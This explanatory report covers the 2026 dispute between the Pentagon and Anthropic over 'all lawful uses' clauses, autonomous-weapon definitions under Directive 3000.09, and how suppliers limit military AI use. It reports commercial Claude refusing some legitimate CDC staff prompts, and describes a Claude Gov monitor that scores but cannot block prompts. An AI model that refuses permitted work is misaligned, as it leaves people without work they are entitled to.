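# Military demands for AI that can attack without human intervention

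## The dispute in outline, and how commercial AI reaches the military

Armed forces have begun to buy artificial intelligence from the same companies that sell chatbots to the public. The companies attach conditions to the sale, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) set out to remove them. The central dispute is over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would not allow Claude to be used in autonomous warfare or in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon maintained that it must have the model for every lawful purpose and that no supplier may veto military operations.

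In July 2025 Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed contracts with the Pentagon, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the administration accepted the company's restrictions when it awarded the contract, according to Brianna Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum that required an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept it. Anthropic declined. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier's products from defence systems and contracts on security grounds. The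 U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives these dates, held the designation unlawful on 27 August. But Hegseth had made a second designation under a different statute, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. In early October the Pentagon stated that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported.

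That statement may be broader than the facts. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, nor for the things Anthropic refuses to do (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His answer leaves room for other uses. The litigation also continues. Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

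### What the military is buying

Claude is a large language model. A company makes such a model by feeding a program an enormous quantity of text and adjusting the program's billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which words come next. The finished model produces an answer by predicting it piece by piece, and can in this way summarise a document, translate it, answer questions about it or write software. If the user connects the model to tools, such as a database or a program that runs code, it can carry out a task of many steps without being directed at each one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that a model's output can diverge from its makers' goals or reproduce mistaken judgments from its training data, and that the risk grows when the model acts with little supervision.

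Much of these models' appeal is that they were not designed for a particular military task, so one product can serve a cyber unit, a recruiter and an intelligence analyst. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives examples from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. He said that an AI agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that another tool, for officials guarding the football World Cup, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick's own team built the tools, and his figures measure speed rather than accuracy.

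Users' behaviour is perhaps better evidence of demand. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that after Hegseth's order, Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors said they were reluctant to give Claude up. Staff had used it to query large datasets and write software, and some went back to doing the queries by hand in Excel. One contractor called Claude the best model available and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and contractors who had built on Claude had an interest in keeping it.

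In December 2025, Michael gave part of the reason the Pentagon does not build its own AI when he said that the department had very little to show for the past five years of work on it (DefenseScoop, 2025). Another reason is that a commercial supplier spreads the cost of training over all its other customers.

### From the supplier to the soldier

Claude's route into the military is the best documented, because the parties had to describe it in court. Anthropic trains the model and makes dedicated versions for national-security customers, called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor and has no further part in deployment. The model runs on a cloud company's servers or inside a contractor's software, and soldiers and analysts use it through that company's platform.

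The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. According to Military Times, Claude was also the first AI model approved to operate on classified military networks. Before each new Claude model enters service, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare the results with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

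Once the model is in service, Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Changing its behaviour requires training a new model, which has to pass the tests again. The evidence for this came from Anthropic, an interested party, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted it. The appeals court gave more weight to the stage before deployment and considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

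American personnel mostly reach commercial models through one of two platforms. The War Department launched GenAI.mil, the general one, on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the first model (War Department, 2025). It is for a workforce that Google Cloud (2025) put at 3 million civilian and military personnel. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), ChatGPT after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The platform handles unclassified work. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the uses of the military version of ChatGPT.

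By September more than 2 million people were using GenAI.mil in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million are heavy users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The dispute over autonomous weapons started with GenAI.mil, though this use of it has little to do with weapons. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on the platform, and during those talks the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them and kept two.

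The Maven Smart System is much closer to the fighting. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built it with the Pentagon, and it runs on Amazon's cloud. It gives troops a single picture of the intelligence from many sensors, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* (“The Pentagon's problems with AI”) relays a BBC account of the steps, based on people familiar with the system. Analysts look through satellite images and drone footage in Maven. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential military targets. The technology also helped prepare one-page reports for superiors. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven provided real-time targeting and target prioritisation for the American campaign in Iran.

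In these accounts, which rest largely on unnamed sources, Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets or plans but leaves the order to attack to a person. The language model is a replaceable component. In March, a Marine Corps colonel said his service would keep using Maven without Claude, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

A government can replace a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but only slowly. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of the prompts and workflows in Maven. The head of one defence contractor told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Hegseth had allowed six months, which ran out at the end of August, and the BBC's sources said the Pentagon was still using Claude for analysis and intelligence in the week before its October statement. The difficulty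 of switching probably made the dispute more heated, since the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms in peacetime and then found the product embedded in software that it needed for a war.

### How a supplier can limit use

A usage limit is a supplier's ban on a particular use, even where the law allows it. People in the dispute often call it a red line. Suppliers can impose one through a usage policy, a negotiated contract term, or training that makes the model refuse.

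A usage policy is a document that a supplier writes for a whole class of customers, who must agree to it to get access. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than its commercial one. In January 2026 the partner policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For ordinary commercial customers, Anthropic can enforce its policy with software that detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called the policy a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic has no technical power to enforce.

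In practice, the company depends on its customers' good faith and on what it happens to hear. Shanahan told The Philadelphia Inquirer that after American forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an image circulated showing Claude operating alongside Maven during the operation.

A contract term is a promise that the supplier negotiates with one buyer. As with any contract, if the supplier learns of a breach, it can end the agreement or go to court. A term can also create practical checks. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly keeps its models in the cloud and places security-cleared engineers inside the department, according to Rosen, who notes that the contract was not public. These engineers may notice misuse that a supplier outside a classified network would not see.

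Refusal works differently because no one has to monitor how the model is used. The supplier trains the model to decline certain requests, and that training stays in effect on any network where the model runs. An "all lawful uses" clause removes the written limits but does not by itself change how the model responds. Enforcement then depends on how well the training works, since the model may carry out a forbidden request or decline a legitimate one. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had the second problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Nobody at the agency appears to have suspected malice, but the appeals court cited past refusals in support of the supply-chain designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

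### The rules for a lawful attack

When the Pentagon asks for all lawful uses, the law that matters most for an attack is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. It limits whom and what a force may attack, and how. Its fullest treaty text is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon accepts the three basic rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack in its manual on the law of war.

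Distinction means that a force may direct its attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Suppose analysts find a warehouse that seems to hold rockets, twenty metres from a row of houses. The warehouse is a military objective if the enemy uses it to store rockets and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The houses are not military objectives, and neither is the warehouse if it turns out to hold flour instead.

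Proportionality applies once the target itself is lawful. A commander who expects the blast to kill people in the houses may still lawfully attack, unless the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. Destroying rockets that the enemy will fire tonight brings a greater advantage than destroying rockets left to rust, and the commander has to weigh that advantage against the number of people likely to be at home.

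Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. The attacker must verify that the rockets are there, choose a weapon and a time that will do less harm to the houses, and give a warning if circumstances permit. If a drone then shows families sheltering in the warehouse, the commander must reconsider the strike and call it off if it would now break either of the other rules.

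A language model inside a system like Maven can supply facts for all of these judgments, including what the building contains, how many people live next to it, and how old the picture is. Lawyers assess the commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time, so their assessment depends a good deal on whether anyone had the chance to check the model's answer before the strike.

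## What counts as offensive action without human intervention

An attack involves finding, selecting and engaging a target, and whether anyone checks the target before the strike depends on which of these steps people do themselves. Finding means detecting an object with a sensor and having a person or a program work out what it probably is. Selecting means choosing that object to strike. Engaging means using force against it, from the release of the weapon to the impact.

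Machines have found and engaged targets for decades without much controversy. For example, a radar detects an aircraft, a pilot chooses it as the target, and a guided missile steers itself to it. The present dispute is mostly about machines selecting targets, and about weapons that select and then engage a target with no person involved in between.

Military writers describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop if the machine cannot strike until a person approves that particular attack. A human is on the loop if the machine selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if nobody can approve or stop the attack in time. An operator with a stop button can therefore be out of the loop, for example when the enemy jams the radio link, or when the weapon needs two seconds to attack and the operator needs five to stop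 it. The labels depend only on who acts at which step, so a person who approves a target every few seconds is still in the loop, however little thought goes into each approval.

Someone always switches the weapon on, so "without human intervention" can only mean that no human makes a decision between activation and impact. For any given system, it helps to identify the last human decision and how much of the attack that decision determined.

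### Competing definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's official definitions are in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. Its glossary classes a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can select targets and engage them "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator can override also count, and the directive calls these "operator-supervised". The definition therefore covers weapons with a human on the loop and weapons with a human out of the loop, although the directive uses neither phrase.

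A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may do nearly everything else, including detecting and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking those the operator selects, choosing when to fire and guiding the munition to the target.

Much then depends on what counts as a specific target group. The directive gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class or type of target, such as a model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against six tanks on a ridge road has selected the targets, but if the operator sends it against any tank of that model in the valley, the weapon selects them.

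In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan considers it uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, even within the original area, because doing so would arguably break the link to the human choice.

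The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, similarly defined autonomous weapons in 2021 as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In the ICRC's explanation, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

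*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats the two definitions as variations of one predominant view, which Human Rights Watch shares, and points out that this view covers mundane weapons that have existed for decades. The definitions do largely agree, but their differences matter in borderline cases. The Pentagon's test is whether an operator selected the target, while the ICRC's explanation depends on what the user knows about the strike. On the ICRC's wording, the hunt for the scattered tanks looks autonomous, because the commander no longer knows which vehicle a drone will hit, or where. The ICRC's wording also fits a mine, which is triggered by anything that matches a crude profile, such as a certain weight, but the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

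Some governments have defined autonomy much more narrowly. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level intent and direction", according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* The paper calls the Pentagon's definition more realistic. Under the British definition, a government could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still field a munition that picks its own targets.

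The directive's glossary does not define "fully autonomous weapons", the phrase used in the 2026 contract dispute. If the phrase means only weapons with a human out of the loop, a supplier that forbids them would still permit supervised weapons that select their own targets. A ban on everything the Pentagon classes as autonomous would also cover defensive guns that navies have used since the 1980s.

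### Support software, planners, defence and cyber

Maven and other decision-support systems are not weapons, since a person still orders the attack. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees. They argue that objections to one kind of military AI often do not apply to another. For example, a common worry about decision support is that officers will accept recommendations without checking them enough, which makes little sense as an objection to a weapon that makes no recommendations.

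Whether software counts as part of an autonomous weapon can depend on what receives its output. Palantir claims that its MetaConstellation platform, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, can notify users when the data meet conditions they have set. The software is decision support if the notification goes to an officer, but it would be part of an autonomous weapon if the same signal went straight to a missile launcher, even though it analysed the data in the same way.

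An AI planner, which turns a commander's aim into orders for individual weapons, is harder to classify. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan, test and execute multi-step actions, and Tan finds it unclear where this would fall under the directive, whose definitions concern weapon systems. A planner on a headquarters server is not obviously a weapon, but it could assign one drone to each vehicle it has identified, and each drone could then fly to its vehicle and destroy it. Considered alone, each drone only engages a target it was given, much like a guided missile.

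Under the directive's glossary, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selected the target, and an operator must be a person. No person selected the vehicle, so the planner's choice cannot make the drone semi-autonomous. It makes more sense to treat the planner and the drones as one autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not publicly adopted that reading.

In ordinary speech, a defensive weapon responds to an incoming attack close to whatever it protects, while an offensive one goes out to strike. But international humanitarian law calls violence an "attack" whether it is offensive or defensive, so the same rules on protecting civilians apply to both kinds of weapon. The directive does not define "offensive", though it treats some local defence more leniently. This makes sense because an incoming missile is seldom a civilian object and the crew may have only seconds to respond.

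One machine can also fall into several categories. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and whose classification depends on its operating mode. A contract that bans a category of weapon might therefore permit a system in one mode and forbid it in another.

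The directive covers physical and non-physical force but excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters in January 2023 that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department did not think it necessary to add them to this one, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The exclusion depends on the means of attack, not the harm, so an agent that shuts down a city's power supply could kill hospital patients without being a weapon under the directive.

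### Six cases

The table applies the directive's glossary to six generic systems. The directive does not mention language models, so the planner's classification is an interpretation of the text.

| System | Last human decision | What that decision fixed | Place of the human | Status under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Switching on automatic mode | The ship to protect, the period, and the speed and course that mark an object as a threat | On the loop, if the crew has time to stop it | Autonomous and operator-supervised; exempt from senior review when it protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles |
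| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Launching it | The search area, the flight time and the type of radar signal | Out of the loop, unless an operator can call it off | Autonomous; needs senior review |
| Drone that locks on after its operator has chosen the target | Choosing the target | The individual object | In the loop | Semi-autonomous; exempt from senior review |
| Target-list generator with human approval | Approving each target and ordering the strike | The individual target, and usually the weapon and the time | In the loop | Not a weapon system; outside the directive |
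| Language model that divides a commander's order among a drone swarm | Giving the order | The aim, and as much about the area and the targets as the order contains | On the loop or out of it, if the order leaves the targets open | Unsettled; best classed as autonomous if the model chooses the targets |
| Software agent that chooses which networks to attack | Starting the agent | The aim, and any list of permitted or forbidden networks | On the loop or out of it | Cyber capability; outside the directive |

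A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, is the usual example of one that finds its own targets. From the ground, it may look like a drone that locks on to a target its operator has seen and chosen, since both are small aircraft that fly themselves into a target. But the Harpy's crew chooses only a type of signal, and the radar it eventually hits may not be switched on at the time of launch.

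The drone may not always qualify as semi-autonomous. Under the directive, a munition that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous only if its crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker has only the chosen target in view when it switches on. That is realistic for a lone truck on a desert road but not for a truck in a column of similar ones. A drone may also lose contact with its operator near the end of its flight and rely on software to finish the attack. If the software can switch to a similar target when it loses the original, the drone is an autonomous weapon for the rest of the flight.

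Even with identical software, how much the language model decides depends almost entirely on the commander's wording. If the order is to destroy three launchers at given coordinates, the commander has selected the targets and the model only decides which drone goes where. If the order is to clear the valley of air defences, the model must decide what counts as an air defence, which ones to hit and when to stop.

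The directive can place stricter requirements on a system that decides less for itself. The radar-hunting weapon needs approval from senior officials, while the software agent, whose operator may have chosen only its goal, needs no approval under this directive. Other rules apply to cyber operations, but a contract that used the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon would probably not cover the agent.

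### Area and time

Two weapons in the same category can differ enormously in how long and how widely they search without supervision. In a hypothetical example, a commander clears one weapon to look for targets over 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes, and another to look over 2,000 square kilometres for 48 hours. Multiplying area by time gives 10 square-kilometre-hours of unsupervised search for the first weapon and 96,000 for the second, or 9,600 times as much.

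The larger the product, the more often the weapon will meet something its commander did not foresee. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a civilian vehicle the software could mistake for a target appears once in every 1,000 square-kilometre-hours, and that the weapon's sensors cover the whole area all the time. The short clearance would produce an average of one such encounter per hundred missions, and the long one 96 per mission. If the software were wrong in one of every hundred encounters, the short clearance would lead to a mistaken attack about once in 10,000 missions, and the long one about once per mission.

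The measure is crude because a thousand square kilometres of open sea may contain fewer civilians than a single street, and a real sensor sees only part of its area at any moment. The multiplication also doesn't account for the commander's information going out of date during the search. A commander who has just looked over 20 square kilometres with a surveillance drone has a fair idea of who will be there for the next half hour, but nobody can know who will drive through 2,000 square kilometres over the next two days.

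The directive sets no numerical limits on time or area. A weapon must complete its attacks within a timeframe and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. A two-day search over a whole province would meet this requirement if the commander intended it, so the real constraint has to come from the officials who review the weapon and from the law of armed conflict.

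### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive allows autonomous weapons to be built and used under certain conditions. The main one is that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a human approves each strike. For malfunctions, the directive requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job. Its definition of failure specifies that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

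Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group of lawyers, testers and military planners supports the officials.

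At the development stage, the officials must verify from the design and plans that the weapon can keep to limits of time and area, that its method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to anything other than the target, and that its developers have planned realistic tests against an enemy who tries to fool it. They also need a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, tests must have assessed it under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and the lawyers must have completed their review.

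A weapon that has passed review needs another if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets change beyond what the earlier approval covered. A commercial AI supplier may release a new model every few months, and someone would have to decide whether the replacement was different enough to require a new review.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
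- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases with personnel, or crewed vehicles and ships, from sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment

The two exemptions for defence apply only to weapons that select equipment, such as missiles or drones, as targets. A sentry gun that selected people would need the full review even if it stayed in one place. Exempt weapons must still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

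The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who take part in the review may request a waiver, and the directive sets no time limit. On its face, a waiver removes only the review, so the requirements for human judgment, testing and compliance with the law of war remain in force. Congress has required notice of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

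Outsiders know little about how the review has worked. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. When campaigners raised the matter in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the Pentagon had kept the cases secret. Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that the January 2023 revision made the process clearer, with a flowchart and the new working group, but added no major new limits on development.

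Tan writes that, on a natural reading of the directive, the American military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. That may be true in practice, and Tan knows of no reports to the contrary, but the text would allow officials to approve one at any time. Tan also mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, as a programme that might eventually produce such a weapon.

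### Legal rank and the 2026 update

A directive is an internal Pentagon order that ranks below treaties and acts of Congress, and the department can change it without a vote. Deputy secretaries issued both the 2012 and the 2023 versions, and the secretary of defense or the president can order a new one. So far, Congress has mostly required information rather than imposed limits. The secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, and must report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

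An autonomous weapon can comply with the law and still breach the directive, for instance because no one has submitted it for review. This matters for AI contracts because the Pentagon could fix the breach by granting a waiver or rewriting its own policy, without the supplier's consent.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered such a rewrite. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, controllable and respectful of the chain of command, but also for faster adoption. It does not specify whether the senior review should become looser or stricter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September and reported that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text does require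 realistic tests of any weapon that incorporates AI, but it has nothing specific to language models.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the law requires notice to the committees, not the public. The 2023 text therefore remains the best available guide to the policy, though it may no longer be in force.

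The Pentagon did change a different document in April, when it revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure by which American forces decide what to strike. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that foresees a move from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. It describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon.

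Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Under the directive's definition, a ship's defence gun in automatic mode does both, so the statement can be accurate only if "AI technologies" excludes such guns. It is also unclear whether the term includes a language model that directs a swarm.

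## The demand that AI be open to "all lawful uses"

Directive 3000.09 governs what the Pentagon's own staff may build and use, whereas the demand that led to the break with Anthropic concerns suppliers. That demand takes up two sentences near the end of a six-page memorandum on AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued in Hegseth's name on 9 January. The memorandum was one of three issued that day that together set an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

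### The wording and the contracts it covers

In the first of the two sentences, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the second, he ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The under secretary had 180 days, until 8 July, to do so. Officials later phrased the same demand as "all lawful purposes" or "all lawful uses".

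The order covers any contract for AI services, regardless of how the department plans to use them. A contract for a personnel clerks' chatbot needs the clause as much as one for a model inside a targeting system. The phrase "through which" also seems to include contracts with cloud companies and prime contractors, which gave much of the military its access to Claude. Hegseth did not define "AI services" or specify whether officials had to reopen existing contracts. They did have to reopen Anthropic's, because it dated from the previous July.

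The department had not released the wording of the standard clause when LexBlog described the memorandum, and it is unclear whether it has since. Its contracting office did publish templates for AI purchases in October. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the templates carry out a 2025 executive order requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers may have to hand over their acceptable-use policies and details of their safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Neither account mentions lawful-use language.

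The memorandum does not order attacks without human approval, and it does not mention Directive 3000.09. Two of its seven priority projects come close to the subject. Swarm Forge is a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.) Either project could keep a person in the loop. The clause removes the supplier's power to forbid a lawful use, leaving the department to decide whether to proceed.

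According to Defense One (2026), the demand also means that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. In a speech on 12 January, Hegseth likewise defined responsible AI as truthful AI employed securely "and within the laws governing the activities of the department".

The demand has also spread beyond the Pentagon. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a clause that would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The final version took effect on 19 October. Where it applies, it overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language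 of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A supplier's usage limit conflicts with the clause only if the final text kept the licence or something like it.

President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026, which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, put AI companies' government contracts at risk, but accounts differ on how far it goes. A summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, describes an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* describes a milder rule, under which agencies may terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy aims. A company that asked for a limit once and was refused would risk losing its contracts only under the first reading.

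### Why the Pentagon's assurance did not settle the matter

On 26 February, the evening before Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic wanted to forbid both uses, so the parties' stated positions on what the military should do hardly differed. In the post, which Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports, Parnell also asked for Anthropic's model "for all lawful purposes" and said the department would let no company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

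But Parnell was describing what the department wanted in February 2026. A contract term would have bound the department for as long as the contract ran, even if it changed its mind. Hegseth has since announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memorandum of 3 December calls for the department to establish it by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The plan suggests that the department expects to use much more autonomy, and that the boundary between weapons that people supervise and weapons that they don't will come up often. It does not contradict Parnell, because the command could use only supervised weapons.

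Parnell's assurance is also hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as human involvement. If switching a weapon on is enough, he conceded nothing. If more is required, he ruled out the automatic mode of a ship's defence gun, which the Navy has no intention of giving up.

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports a related complaint from a senior administration official, who argued that there was considerable grey area around both of Anthropic's limits. The official said it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or to find Claude unexpectedly blocking some of them. This is a fair point about any vague prohibition. But the "all lawful uses" clause leaves the categories vague and frees the department from having to persuade anyone outside it that a doubtful case is permitted.

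Two incidents made each side less willing to let the other decide doubtful cases. According to a defence official, Under Secretary Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and Amodei replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and the company would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives both versions. After the capture of Maduro, the official who spoke to Axios claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the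 department, or with industry partners outside routine technical talks.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about either conversation, but the conflicting accounts suggest distrust. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons under President Biden, thought it was mutual. He told The Washington Post that the Pentagon doubted Anthropic would be a reliable vendor and that Anthropic feared misuse of its technology.

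Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because, according to Amodei, present models are not reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he supported partially autonomous ones of the kind Ukraine uses. If reliability was the real reason for Anthropic's limit, the parties were largely arguing about who decides when the models are good enough, and the clause gives that decision to the department.

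### What "lawful" excludes

Lawyers use "lawful" for compliance with statutes, treaties and the constitution. For autonomous weapons, these leave more open than a reader might expect.

American statutes punish war crimes and ban certain weapons, such as biological ones, but no federal statute bans weapons that select their own targets. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted in Security Management, argued that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A provision from Senator Mark Kelly in the annual defence bill would ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). In the autumn, War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*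 reported that the Senate version of the bill had been stuck since July.

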